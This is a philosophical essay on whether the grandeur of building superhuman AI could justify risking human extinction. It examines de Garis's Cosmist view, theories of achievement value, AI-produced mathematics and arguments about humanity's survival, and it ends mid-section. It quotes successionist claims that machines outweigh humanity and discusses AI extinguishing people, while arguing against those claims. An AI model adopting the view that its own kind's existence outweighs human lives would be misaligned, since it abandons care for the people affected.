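# How valuing grand achievement can lead people to accept catastrophic AI risk

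## What the attitude is and how its argument runs

Some people believe that building AI far more capable than humans would be so great an achievement that it is worth a serious chance of human extinction. Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, has given one of the plainest statements of this attitude. In the 1990s and early 2000s he designed "artificial brains", large networks of simulated nerve cells, at laboratories in Japan, Belgium and the United States. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) admits at the outset that his work makes him fear for the future. He then asks why he does not stop. He answers that he may be helping to build something godlike, and that the prospect fills him with a "religious awe" that moves him to continue "despite the possible horrible negative consequences".

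An achievement is a result that someone brings about through a difficult process by competent effort. A grand achievement is one that would change the course of history, such as completing science or creating AI far more capable than people. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution, when engines and factories altered how most people in the industrial countries worked and where they lived. The achievement argument is the claim that the greatness of succeeding with transformative AI justifies accepting a real chance of catastrophe. The catastrophe is usually extinction, meaning the death of all human beings, whether or not machines or other life remain. In the outcome de Garis fears most, the machines remain.

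### Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis calls these machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". In a 2008 paper, also called *The Artilect War*, he estimated that the human brain performs about ten thousand trillion operations a second, and that an asteroid-sized computer storing one bit on every atom could run a trillion trillion trillion times faster. Speed alone does not make a machine intelligent, as he admits elsewhere, and the handheld atomic memories he expected by about 2020 have not appeared. But his argument depends only on the premise that machines could come to far exceed people.

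De Garis expects humanity to split over whether to build artilects. He calls those in favour Cosmists, after the cosmos, and those against Terrans, after the Earth. He thinks the disagreement would be bitter enough to start a war that kills billions before any artilect has harmed anyone. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. De Garis doubts that this would avoid the conflict, because Terrans would see a person whose added parts do nearly all the thinking as an artilect in disguise.

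De Garis gives six reasons for the Cosmist position. He finds the "big picture" strongest: a human lives about eighty years, on a planet circling one of 200 billion stars in a single galaxy, while an artilect could live indefinitely, travel, and understand things no human brain can. The second reason is that Cosmism would give scientists a religion that does not conflict with what they know. The third is the attraction of making a god. The fourth is that people are naturally curious and, once the world is rich and comfortable, will grow bored and want a goal equal to their powers. The last two are economic and military momentum. Companies will keep selling smarter machines and defence ministries will keep ordering them, whatever anyone thinks of the big picture. De Garis calls these two reasons "passive". They are forecasts rather than arguments for building artilects, because momentum could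 make artilects hard to stop without giving anyone a reason to want them.

The Terrans' main reason is survival. They would appeal to self-defence and ask how the Cosmists could calculate the risk they propose to run. De Garis expected brain builders to use "evolutionary engineering", in which they vary a design at random, test the variants, keep those that score best, and repeat. Engineers can do this without understanding how the machine works inside, so nobody can say in advance how it will treat people once it is much cleverer than they are. Testing it in the factory may not help, because the test itself could be dangerous if the machine is at least as intelligent as a human. De Garis also lists an instinctive fear of alien beings and the charge that the Cosmists are arrogant because they would be gambling with other people's lives. Moving the work to a distant planet would not answer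 that charge, because the artilects could come back.

Engineers now mostly build AI by methods other than those forecast, but the worry about control remains. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), argued that nobody could control a general superintelligence, because its safeguards would have to work for ever without failing once. Other researchers think the danger is much smaller. The achievement argument does not depend on who is right, so long as the risk is more than negligible.

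De Garis used to end his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. He expected about one in ten to say yes, but the result was usually close to half, and it stayed between 40 and 60 percent even after he rewrote the talk to emphasize the deaths. At first he suspected that people were voting at random on an unfamiliar question, but he later concluded that most of them were torn, as he was. The votes are weak evidence of how many people are drawn to the Cosmist side. He gives no head counts, the audiences had just heard him describe his life's work as a brain builder, and the question called the machines "godlike" but gave no figure for the risk, so a yes vote may have meant accepting only a tiny risk.

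### The argument in four steps

Stripped of the story about a coming war, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Creating AI vastly more capable than people would be a supreme achievement.
2. An achievement of that order is valuable in itself, apart from whether it makes anyone's life go better.
3. Its value can outweigh the loss of everything else, humanity included.
4. So it is acceptable to run some real chance of extinction in order to bring it about.

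All four steps are in de Garis's writing, though he doesn't number them. Step 1 has support throughout the book. He calls building artilects a magnificent goal for humanity and compares it to climbing Everest. He also writes, "An artilect would be a magnificent pyramid," connecting the goal with the wish to leave a mark after death that he thinks drove the pharaohs.

For step 2, De Garis imagines a visitor with godlike technology who comes to Earth three billion years ago, when bacteria are the only life, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything with more than one cell. There will be no plants or animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis expects readers to see this as a tragedy, though he grants that the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic for the bacteria", which got eaten in enormous numbers. If the Ninth was worth those deaths, then whatever artilects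 would produce might be worth billions of human deaths, even if people aren't intelligent enough to appreciate it.

The story proves less than de Garis wants. A reader may call the visitor's act a tragedy because it prevented countless enjoyable lives, which is a reason about welfare. As far as anyone knows, bacteria have no plans, attachments or fear of dying, so using them up wrongs nobody, which is hardly true of people. Multicellular life also came about without anyone's effort, so if its absence would be a loss, the story supports the value of a certain *result*, not the value of someone's having accomplished it. De Garis does not distinguish the two. He wants artilects to exist because they would be magnificent, but he also wants people, including himself, to build them, and he says he would be proud to be remembered as the "father of the artificial brain".

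De Garis states step 3 most bluntly in an essay from the same year, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001). He says he would consider the end of the human species a smaller tragedy than the artilects never being born. "This sounds monstrous, and it is, in human terms," he writes, but one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He does not derive this figure, which is close to his estimate of how much faster an artilect could process information. He also gives no reason to think that worth rises with speed, and a pocket calculator does sums faster than any person without being worth more than one.

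De Garis's own view of the universe makes step 3 harder to defend. He says it is almost certain that countless other civilizations have arisen across the universe and built artilects. If so, one planet's refusal to build them would hardly matter at the scale he asks people to adopt. Humanity would lose the achievement of building them itself, which seems a much smaller loss than a cosmic tragedy.

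Step 4 is de Garis's definition of a Cosmist, someone who wants artilects built and therefore accepts the risk that they will exterminate people. Expected value helps explain how a prize can justify a risk. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays $100 on heads and costs $40 on tails has an expected value of $50 minus $20, or $30, so on average it is worth taking. De Garis does not do this calculation for artilects. He only predicts that Cosmists will one day discuss how small a risk has to be before it is "acceptable", and that Terrans will be appalled to hear them.

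If one artilect outweighs all of humanity many times over, as de Garis holds, then even certain extinction is acceptable provided the artilects come into being, and the discussion is pointless. The argument then becomes one for successionism, the view that it is acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Anyone who wants only the milder conclusion, that a limited chance of extinction is tolerable, needs a weaker version of step 3 and has to say where the limit falls and which disaster they mean. De Garis pictures a disaster in which the project succeeds and the artilects then kill humanity, so what he values most survives. If the project instead killed everyone and left nothing magnificent behind, the great value of success would not make up for the loss.

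De Garis also thought it premature to stop work in 2001, because he believed human-level machines were decades off and the simpler ones before them would clean houses and teach children. He says he wrote the book so that people could halt the Cosmists in time if the majority chose to. He called himself a Terran in public but considered himself a Cosmist in private. The summary of a long interview with him, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), describes him as still torn between the grandeur and the danger.

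### Two senses of "rationalize"

Rationalizing a choice can mean giving reasons that justify it, or looking for reasons for doing what one already wants to do. A man who buys a sports car and then talks about its resale value is rationalizing in the second sense, even if everything he says about resale value is true.

Both senses of "rationalization" fit de Garis. When he predicts that first-class minds will devote themselves to "the intellectual rationalization of the two rival cases", he seems to mean justification. But he also describes lying awake thinking about what artilects could do, "persuading myself" with the Cosmist arguments, and then waking hours later from a nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants. Awe keeps him at work on the book's first page, three chapters before the arguments appear. He also had a career and a hoped-for reputation at stake. He expected the heads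 of the future AI industry to turn Cosmist too, because it would be "very much in their self-interest".

None of this refutes the argument, because whether steps 1 to 4 are sound doesn't depend on who finds them convenient. The motive does affect how far to trust a person who says the risk is small when he has every reason to want it to be. In de Garis's case, his conduct is some evidence against this suspicion. He went out of his way to publicize the danger and invited the public to shut down his own field, which he would have had no reason to do if he were only looking for an excuse.

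### Other reasons for taking the same risk

A person can do everything a Cosmist does without believing any of this. Four other motives lead to the same conduct.

The most sympathetic motive is saving lives from disease and ageing. A researcher whose mother has Alzheimer's disease may want powerful AI soon because it might find a treatment in time, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a general argument of this sort based on life expectancy. Someone else may want to maximize total wellbeing, and accept the danger because a good outcome could fill the galaxy with happy lives. People may also support building AI without any enthusiasm for it, because they believe somebody else will build it anyway. An American defence official might dread artilects and still fund them, for fear that China would otherwise have more intelligent robot soldiers. A manufacturer may keep making its household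 robots more intelligent simply for profit, because customers replace last year's model with one that talks better.

One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what would remove each person's reason for building risky AI. The researcher would no longer need it if an ordinary drug cured the disease. The believer in total wellbeing should lose interest on learning that the galaxy's future inhabitants would feel nothing. The defence official could stop if every rival agreed to a binding and verifiable halt, and the manufacturer would stop if nobody were buying. None of these discoveries would remove the reason of someone moved by achievement. That person would lose it on learning, for instance, that such a machine was easy to build, or that visitors from space were about to hand one over ready made. The researcher would gladly accept the visitors' machine, but the person moved by achievement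 would feel that the thing most worth doing had gone.

In practice, people combine these motives. De Garis uses the making of gods, the trade in robots and the arms race as arguments for a single cause, all in one chapter. An accelerationist, who wants technology developed as fast as possible, or the head of an AI company may appeal to several of these motives in one speech. If a speaker praises the grandeur of AI and also promises that it will cure cancer, that doesn't show which of the two they would risk extinction for.

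## What makes an achievement valuable

If visitors from space handed over a finished artilect, people would have the machine but would not have achieved anything. Philosophers who write about achievement try to explain what is missing in such a case and why it matters. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015), which she has also summarized in a short essay, gives the most developed answer.

In Bradford's view, an achievement is a process that leads to a product. The product can be a separate thing, such as a novel, or the activity itself, such as a performance of a sonata. An acorn's growth into an oak also leads to a product but is not an achievement, so she also requires that the process be difficult and that the person competently cause the product.

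For Bradford, difficulty depends on how much effort the person has to make, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most adults. Similarly, a climber who reaches the top of Everest has achieved something, while a helicopter passenger who lands there has not. Only fairly intense effort counts. Hasko von Kriegstein explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016) that otherwise a task that takes almost no effort could count as more difficult than an hour of exhausting work if it went on long enough.

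The competence condition rules out flukes. In *Failure*, a later paper, Bradford imagines a beginner called Charlie who swings at a golf ball while facing the wrong way. A bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. Charlie has not achieved a hole-in-one, because he had no idea what he was doing. Bradford requires people to have enough justified true beliefs about how their actions bring about the result, and they need more of them to build a robot than to tie a shoe. The method does not have to be one that would usually work. A runner who narrowly beats a strong field has achieved something, and so have the developers of penicillin, who had a lucky start with a mouldy dish but then worked long and deliberately to turn the mould into a drug.

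### Effort and the will

Bradford rejects the obvious explanation that achievements matter because they produce good things, since many admired achievements produce almost nothing. Crossing a finishing line, for example, is worth very little in itself. She also imagines two novelists who write equally good books. Smith has the usual frustrations, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog and struggles with his mental health. Bradford thinks Jones's achievement is clearly greater, and since the books are equally good, the difference must come from the process of writing them.

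Bradford explains how difficulty could be good by appealing to perfectionism, the view that developing and exercising human capacities is good in itself, apart from happiness. Perfectionists since Aristotle have counted reason among these capacities, and Bradford adds the will, our ability to exert effort. Doing something difficult exercises the will, doing it competently exercises reason, and she thinks combining the two in one process adds further value. Every achievement has this value regardless of what it produces, and any value in the product is additional.

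Suppose that someone stumbles on a cure for cancer without realizing what it is. Sukaina Hirji criticizes Bradford in *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018), but agrees with her that this person has not achieved something great. The patients recover just as they would if the search had taken forty years. But nobody exercised much will or understanding in finding the cure, so all the value is in the cure itself. For the same reason, a defender of the achievement argument cannot count the cures that AI might find as part of the value of achieving.

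### Why grand goals rank high

Nothing so far makes a grand achievement better than a small one that takes as much effort. Hirji points out that a third grader who struggles through a sum may achieve as much, in Bradford's essential sense, as a brilliant mathematician who finds a new proof. The mathematician's product may be worth more, but achieving it is equally valuable. This gives little support to a Cosmist, who wants building artilects to be the greatest thing anyone could do.

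The philosopher Thomas Hurka offers a better basis for that claim in *Perfectionism* (1993), which ranks goals by their generality. A goal has greater extent when it covers more people, more objects or more time, and greater dominance when a person pursues more of their other goals as means to it. Eradicating smallpox had greater extent than vaccinating one child because it covered everyone on Earth from then on. It also had greater dominance because people pursued thousands of smaller goals to achieve it, such as making the vaccine, tracing each outbreak and persuading each village. Hurka similarly values knowing a law of physics that explains many facts more than knowing the number of grains of sand on a beach.

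Transformative AI ranks near the top by this measure. It would affect everyone, perhaps permanently, and the people building it organize chip design, power stations, software and much of their own lives around it. So Hurka's account supports step 1 of the achievement argument, that creating such AI would be a supreme achievement.

A goal's wide scope gives only limited support to taking risks for it. Scope measures how much a goal includes, not whether the goal is good, so conquering a continent also has wide scope. Wide scope also makes failure worse. Bradford holds that goals higher in a person's hierarchy matter more, and that missing them is a worse failure for the same reason. A runner who misses the qualifying time for the Boston Marathon has failed worse than one who runs the same time in a race that isn't a step toward a larger goal. Keeping humanity alive is also a goal of enormous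 scope. Building transformative AI *without* killing anyone includes everything involved in building it, plus all the work of making it safe. If scope and organization make an achievement grand, then building transformative AI safely is a grander achievement than just building it.

### Pointless feats, effortless genius and crimes

Bradford's emphasis on difficulty seems to imply that people should make their lives harder. Washing clothes on a washboard would be an achievement, and so would hopping a marathon. In *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, Ian Dunkle (2019) gives the example of a writer who injects capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, before starting an academic essay. It is hard to believe that the pain makes the essay a more valuable achievement.

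Bradford mostly accepts the implication that needless difficulty can make an achievement more valuable. People do choose it when nothing else is at stake, as when they bake bread that they could buy. Making laundry harder seems odd because there are usually better things to do. John Danaher discusses a harder case in *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017), in which a scientist looks for a cancer cure while refusing all funding and ignoring all earlier studies. Bradford answers that the added difficulty does make the achievement more valuable, but that the harm to patients from the delay far outweighs the scientist's gain. Danaher is inclined to agree, but he is puzzled by his own experience as a student. He solved mathematical problems by brute force while a friend found short, elegant solutions, and he always thought the friend had achieved more.

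The friend is a modest case of effortless genius. Bradford's example is a virtuoso who plays a Paganini caprice effortlessly. Her theory implies that the performance is no achievement for him, and that an amateur who blunders through the same piece achieves more. She replies that people admire the performance because the piece is difficult for violinists in general, though not for this one. She might add that his years of practice were an achievement. Hirji thinks this leaves something out, because if the virtuoso injures his wrist on the day of the concert, he still has the skill and the years of practice, but he has achieved less than if he had played.

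Critics have proposed several repairs. Von Kriegstein keeps effort as one measure of difficulty but adds a second, how likely an average adult would be to fail at the task. This explains why an Olympic swimmer achieves more than a child who tries equally hard. Dunkle replaces the person's own effort with the effort that competitors would need, so the virtuoso's ease no longer counts against him. The capsaicin also no longer adds to the writer's achievement, because it doesn't make the essay harder for anyone else.

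Hirji drops difficulty as a requirement and says that an achievement tests the limits of some human capacity, such as the will or musical or creative talent. She adapts a story from Virginia Woolf about a brother and sister with equal gifts for poetry. William gets an education and writes masterpieces. Judith, loaded with housework and married against her will, writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. Judith has shown more will, but it seems perverse to say that her obstacles made her achievement better, since they kept her from writing the poems she could have written. Hirji concludes that when an achievement tests creative talent, the quality of the product is part of what makes the achievement valuable.

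Hirji's point seems right, and it makes the achievement argument more plausible in one respect. If products matter to some achievements, building a magnificent machine could be a greater achievement than an equally strenuous hobby. But a disastrous product would also diminish the achievement itself.

The objection about evil achievements is the most relevant to AI. An art heist can be difficult and competently done, and Bradford sees no way to count it as an achievement while excluding terrible crimes. She therefore accepts that even the Holocaust may be an achievement in the descriptive sense, which does not mean it was valuable. But she finds it "schoolmarmish" to say that achieving is worthless whenever the product is bad, since an elaborate practical joke would then be worthless too.

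Bradford's solution is to value the parts separately. The difficult, competent process has positive value, the evil product has negative value, and their combination has further negative value because it involves pursuing something evil. Von Kriegstein notes that an evil achievement can still be good overall if the process is impressive enough. Bradford calls this "the one funny bullet to bite". Von Kriegstein wonders why, having accepted this implication, she worked so hard to avoid similar ones earlier in the book.

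A Cosmist could use this gap to argue that, if an impressive enough process can in principle outweigh an evil product, building artilects might outweigh the extinction that followed. But Bradford sees it as a problem for her theory that a process could ever outweigh an evil product, and she tries to limit this to rare cases. She also gives no scale for comparing effort with deaths, so the Cosmist would have to supply one. Nothing in her account of the will suggests that the hard work of a few thousand engineers could outweigh the lives of eight billion people.

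### When the attempt fails

Bradford claims that even a failure can be an achievement. If a process is difficult and competent enough, it exercises the will and reason even if the person doesn't reach the goal. A climber who turns back just below the summit after weeks of skilled effort has still done something valuable. This could appeal to someone about to gamble on AI, who might hope the attempt will be worthwhile however it turns out.

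Bradford's paper on failure shows how limited this comfort is. She argues that many goals are to do one thing *rather than* another. One runner in the Houston marathon aims to finish among the leaders rather than anywhere lower. Another, in his first race, aims to run the whole course rather than stop to walk. Each fails if he gets the outcome he was trying to avoid. If officials cancel the race just after the start because of a tornado, the runners haven't failed in this sense, even though they haven't succeeded. Bradford thinks that failing is bad in itself, and worse than merely not succeeding, because the purpose of practical reason is to attain people's ends, and in failure it leads to the opposite.

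Suppose a company tries to build AI that helps people rather than killing them. If the AI never works, the engineers have lost years but can take some comfort in having tried well. If it kills everyone, they have caused exactly what they were trying to avoid. Bradford is inclined to think that most of the value comes from effort, which may therefore sometimes outweigh the badness of failing as such. But she also counts the value of whatever the attempt produced, so a failure that leads to a nuclear war may be bad overall "even if it was the result of a very excellent attempt". The same reasoning applies to an AI project that causes extinction, which would be at least as bad as a nuclear war.

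Any comfort would also be limited to the people who made the attempt. Everyone else would die without having attempted anything, and nobody would be left to admire the effort. A convinced Cosmist could avoid calling the outcome a failure, because on Bradford's view success depends on a person's goals. If de Garis wanted artilects to exist whatever they did to humanity, he would have succeeded, and his case would count as an evil achievement rather than a failure.

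### Lives and danger

These theories agree that achievement is a real good, and that even a pleasant life would be missing something without it. This partly supports step 2 of the argument, the claim that a great achievement's value doesn't depend on making anyone's life go better. But Dunkle thinks achievements are good precisely because they make the achiever's own life go better. The theories give much less support to step 3, the claim that this value can outweigh the loss of everything else. Bradford says that duties to others, to one's job and even to oneself often give stronger reasons than achievement does. In the case of the stubborn cancer scientist, she ranks the cure above the achievement of finding it, because lives depend on the cure.

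Extinction would also destroy achievement. Bradford insists that people need not be famous to achieve something valuable. Raising children, subsistence farming and spare-time carpentry are all difficult and take competence, so lives spent on them are lives of achievement. Killing everyone would end billions of such lives and prevent all later ones. A defender of the argument can set that loss aside only by holding that one supreme achievement counts for more than any number of ordinary ones, and neither Bradford's theory nor Hurka's measure of scope establishes that.

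Danger makes an achievement greater only when overcoming it takes effort and competence. The first flight to the Moon would impress people less if it had been as safe as a bus ride. Mountaineers get more credit for climbing Everest without bottled oxygen because they need more strength and judgement to get up and down alive. Russian roulette is extremely dangerous too, but it takes no skill, so the danger doesn't make surviving it an achievement.

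Much of the danger in building AI comes from leaving work out. A company that skips months of safety testing to release first makes its task more dangerous but easier. It does less than a company that builds an equally capable system and finds out how to control it, so on Bradford's theory it achieves less. On von Kriegstein's second measure, a low chance of success makes a task more difficult, but he also requires competence, so the reckless company does not achieve more just by beating worse odds. Someone who wins ten coin tosses in a row has also beaten long odds, without achieving anything. If builders do not understand why their machine does not destroy humanity, humanity's survival is not their achievement. De Garis's "evolutionary engineering", which selects machines by their scores alone, would put its builders in that position.

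### Whose achievement it is when AI does the work

Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, lost a match to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the number one, he could no longer be at the top. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) uses his case to introduce the "achievement gap", which arises when machines produce valuable results for which no person deserves much credit. The achievement gap mirrors the better-known "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame.

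Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, how much the person contributed without relying on luck, how much effort, time and attention they gave it, and how voluntarily they acted. Automation tends to weaken all of these except voluntariness, because it leaves people with less valuable tasks, requires less of them and makes their contribution to the result less direct. People who maintain the machines or follow their instructions lose the most. People who supervise the machines lose less, but even AlphaGo's designers could not claim credit for its winning moves, because the program learned strategies that surprised them. Lucas Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that the thesis that automation creates achievement gaps is ambiguous, because gaps may appear in particular jobs without reducing people's opportunities for achievement overall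 if new ones open elsewhere.

In September 2026 mathematicians faced this problem over one of their most famous questions. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model then checked it by computer.

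OpenAI's staff supervised the agents skillfully. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When nearly 100 agents settled a related question about frictionless fluids, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. They also used the company's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. But the staff did not work out the argument, and their effort lasted days. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Spending that money is not what Bradford means by exercising the will.

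Mathematicians had worked on the idea behind the proof for years. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in Spain, had developed a way to make such equations break down by combining infinitely many layers of well-behaved solutions, but the outside force they used was too rough to meet the prize conditions. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him in a personal capacity, used AI models to extend the method to a smooth force for frictionless fluids. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about their work.

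Buckmaster said publicly that OpenAI might have benefited from what he and Alpöge had typed into its tools. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release. It said anonymized data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It recognized that they were first on the frictionless problem with an outside force, and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

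People disagreed about whom to congratulate. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society, in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), celebrated the result as an achievement of mathematicians and machines together, and said that questions of authorship and credit "will need to be resolved". On a mathematicians' social network, theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed to a prize rule that lets the Clay Institute recognize earlier work on which a solution crucially depends, and imagined the money going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Olga Holtz argued, in a post reported by Torres (2026) in *No. 025*, that the computer check establishes that a proof is correct but not who deserves credit for it.

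Better records might settle the part of the dispute about whether OpenAI behaved fairly, but even then some of the achievement may belong to nobody. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa can take credit for the strategy, and OpenAI can take credit for its engineers building the model and its staff directing it. The agents did the rest of the work. On Bradford's theory, that work is an achievement only if the agents have a will and exert effort, and nobody knows whether they do. Dunkle measures difficulty by what competitors would need, so the work could count as difficult even if the agents found it easy. But he is explaining how achievements make the achiever's life go better, and it is unclear whether an agent has a life that can go better. Martínez-Zoroa said he was very happy for Buckmaster, and added, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves." He missed the achievement of proving the theorem,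 since the theorem itself is the same whoever proves it.

Some mathematicians think the important work remains for people. Benjamin Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems and proofs are only its residue. If so, people still have plenty to achieve after a machine proves a theorem, which fits Scripter's point that a gap in one area need not mean an overall loss. But this holds only as long as people exist to do the understanding.

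The Navier–Stokes case shows that the achievement argument depends on what exactly the achievement is. Completing science would be a grand achievement if people did it, but if they built a machine that completed it without them, their achievement would be the machine. Many of the discoveries that made the machine look worth the risk would be the machine's achievements or nobody's. People also deserve less credit for the machine itself as AI takes over more of the research that produces it. De Garis hoped people would remember him as the father of the artificial brain, but a company whose AI systems design their own successors would have a weaker claim to that title with each generation.

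## Valuing humanity's highest achievements above its survival

Someone who thinks a supreme achievement could outweigh the loss of humanity must think that a history which contains the achievement and then ends is better than a much longer one without it. Most philosophers who have written about humanity's achievements use them to argue for survival, but some of their ideas imply that a short, brilliant history could be better than a long, modest one.

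### Achievement as a reason to survive

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. As Thomas Moynihan describes in an essay on the history of ideas about extinction, Parfit thinks that killing the last one percent makes a bigger difference than killing the first 99 percent. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, so killing everyone could prevent nearly all of civilized history.

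Parfit gives two accounts of what would be lost if humanity went extinct. For classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, the loss would be the happiness that future people could have had. Others care most about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", which are the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community. They think the highest achievements matter most and are still to come.

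Another philosopher, Jonathan Bennett, expressed a similar feeling in 1978. He did not think the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them, but he still wanted humanity to continue. He saw its past as an "exciting story" with long-term endeavours still unfinished, and suggested people might have some duty to finish this "important business". But he treated his view as a personal preference that nobody else had to share. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to find a principle behind this view.

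### Knutzen's unfinished business

Knutzen starts from the human ability to build on what earlier generations learned. Our ancestors took about a million years to get from one style of stone tool to the next, but humans took only a few centuries to get from discovering cells to editing genes. He does not think progress is guaranteed, but he sees no sign that humanity has exhausted its abilities.

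Knutzen then separates projects that have an end point from those that do not. Science is goal-directed because it aims at a systematic understanding of nature, which people can get closer to even if they never reach it. Art has no such goal. Picasso reportedly said after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux that people had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. It makes sense to ask whether people should keep making art, but not whether they should finish it. Knutzen calls the value of continuing something worthwhile "perpetuation-value" and the value of moving a worthwhile project towards its goal "progress-value".

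Most explanations of why extinction would be bad rely on perpetuation-value. Some appeal to the happiness that could go on accumulating forever. Samuel Scheffler thinks that people's present projects depend on humanity continuing, and he emphasizes their wish to preserve what they already love. Knutzen relies instead on progress-value, but he adds that a project isn't worth finishing just because it is unfinished. A climber has a reason to reach the summit only if reaching it would be worthwhile. Similarly, the fact that engineers have started on transformative AI is not a reason to complete it.

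Knutzen also argues that justice cannot explain why humanity should continue. Any future people should have enough to eat, but feeding them is not a reason for them to exist. Finding out whether intelligent life exists elsewhere might be a reason. He thinks such discoveries have value beyond making people better off. He would find a future in which people discovered a unified theory of physics more meaningful, even if the theory made nobody happier.

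This leads him to compare two futures. In one, humanity lasts longer but its culture never flourishes much. In the other, it lasts for less time but reaches its full cultural potential. People are equally well off on average in both, so the longer future contains more total wellbeing. Knutzen calls the shorter one more meaningful and thinks choosing it could be rational.

This is close to the ranking a Cosmist needs, but Knutzen claims much less than a Cosmist does. He says only that there is some reason to choose the more meaningful future, and he allows that wellbeing might almost always outweigh that reason. He does not suppose that reaching humanity's potential ends the shorter future. He also does not prefer short histories as such. In a companion case, the longer future has fewer people but makes more progress than the shorter one, which has a huge population. He finds the longer future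 more meaningful, even though it again contains less total wellbeing.

Knutzen admits that unfinished business would give no reason to regret extinction if humanity had completed every valuable goal-directed project, or had never started any. He accepts that unfinished business would be very implausible as a complete account of why extinction is bad, but he offers it as only one reason among several.

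This concession doesn't support Cosmism, though a Cosmist might cite it. AI that completed science would remove one of humanity's reasons to continue, but that wouldn't give humanity a reason to stop. Similarly, a student who finishes her degree has one less reason to stay in town, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to throw her out.

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, doubts that human history has the shape of a story and argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it does not matter when humanity ends. Knutzen can accept the first point because he needs only particular projects with goals, not a story for the whole species. It is harder for him to show why finishing those projects matters apart from the people who care about them. He considers a case in which people form a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, but nobody ever sees it or enjoys taking part. That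 would be pointless, but Knutzen replies that science differs because it aims at something valuable and gives meaning to the lives of those who contribute. His reply is reasonable, but it makes his view less useful to anyone who would accept the death of all the contributors.

### Whether the reason can run out

In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that humanity's history can be meaningful in the way a person's life can. He follows the philosopher Susan Wolf, who thinks a life gets its meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects. Wolf counts ongoing activities as projects, so Masny concludes that collective meaning has no natural end point. People can finish building Barcelona's Sagrada Família basilica, but they can't finish making art. Most countries have outlawed slavery, but upholding the ban takes continual effort. Completing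 science would therefore leave plenty of meaningful things to do.

Masny also holds that humanity's future can matter in this way even if humanity has not yet started a project. Wolf describes a person, the Blob, who spends life in "hazy passivity". Just as the Blob has a reason to take up a project, a humanity without collective projects would have a reason to start some.

Masny's third disagreement is about time. Knutzen objects that, on the utilitarian view, a single crowded generation could be better than a trillion generations if it contained more wellbeing. Masny thinks a view based on meaning has the same feature. If billions of people complete science together in fifty years, their history seems as meaningful as one in which the same number of people do equivalent work over five thousand years. This might encourage someone who favours a short, intense history, but Masny is comparing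 two ways of completing the same project. If humanity survives afterwards, it can go on making art and improving its institutions, so the history that continues should be more meaningful.

In a 2025 paper, Owen Clifton raises a different problem for the view that extinction matters because it would end rational activity. Many people object to utilitarianism on the grounds that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. Clifton makes a parallel objection to the rational-activity view, saying that we have reason to make people rational but not to create rational people. He also notes that utilitarianism struggles to explain why losing a utopian future would be terrible but losing a dystopian one would not, because a large enough dystopia could contain more net happiness. He thinks the rational-activity view faces similar objections, and that they are harder to answer.

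Clifton's objection seems to apply to achievement too, since it is not obvious that we should create people so that they can achieve things. Knutzen has a partial answer, because he wants people to finish valuable projects already under way and does not claim that more achievements are always better. Masny can't give this answer, because he says humanity would have a reason to start projects from nothing. The comparison between utopia and dystopia is a problem for both, since slaves could in principle complete physics under a tyrant, and that future might look very good if achievement were all that mattered.

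Another way to defend survival is to value humanity itself instead of what it produces. Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that sustaining humanity is the proper response to its value. People who value a painting for itself would not burn it in exchange for a slightly better one. By the same reasoning, a superior machine would not be enough to justify losing humanity, although de Garis thinks it would be. Fanciullo (2024) rejects theories that add such values to wellbeing in *Why prevent human extinction?*, because he thinks they inevitably produce conflicts between values. Knutzen's two futures are an example of such a conflict, and Knutzen has no rule for settling it.

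### Counting only the highest peaks

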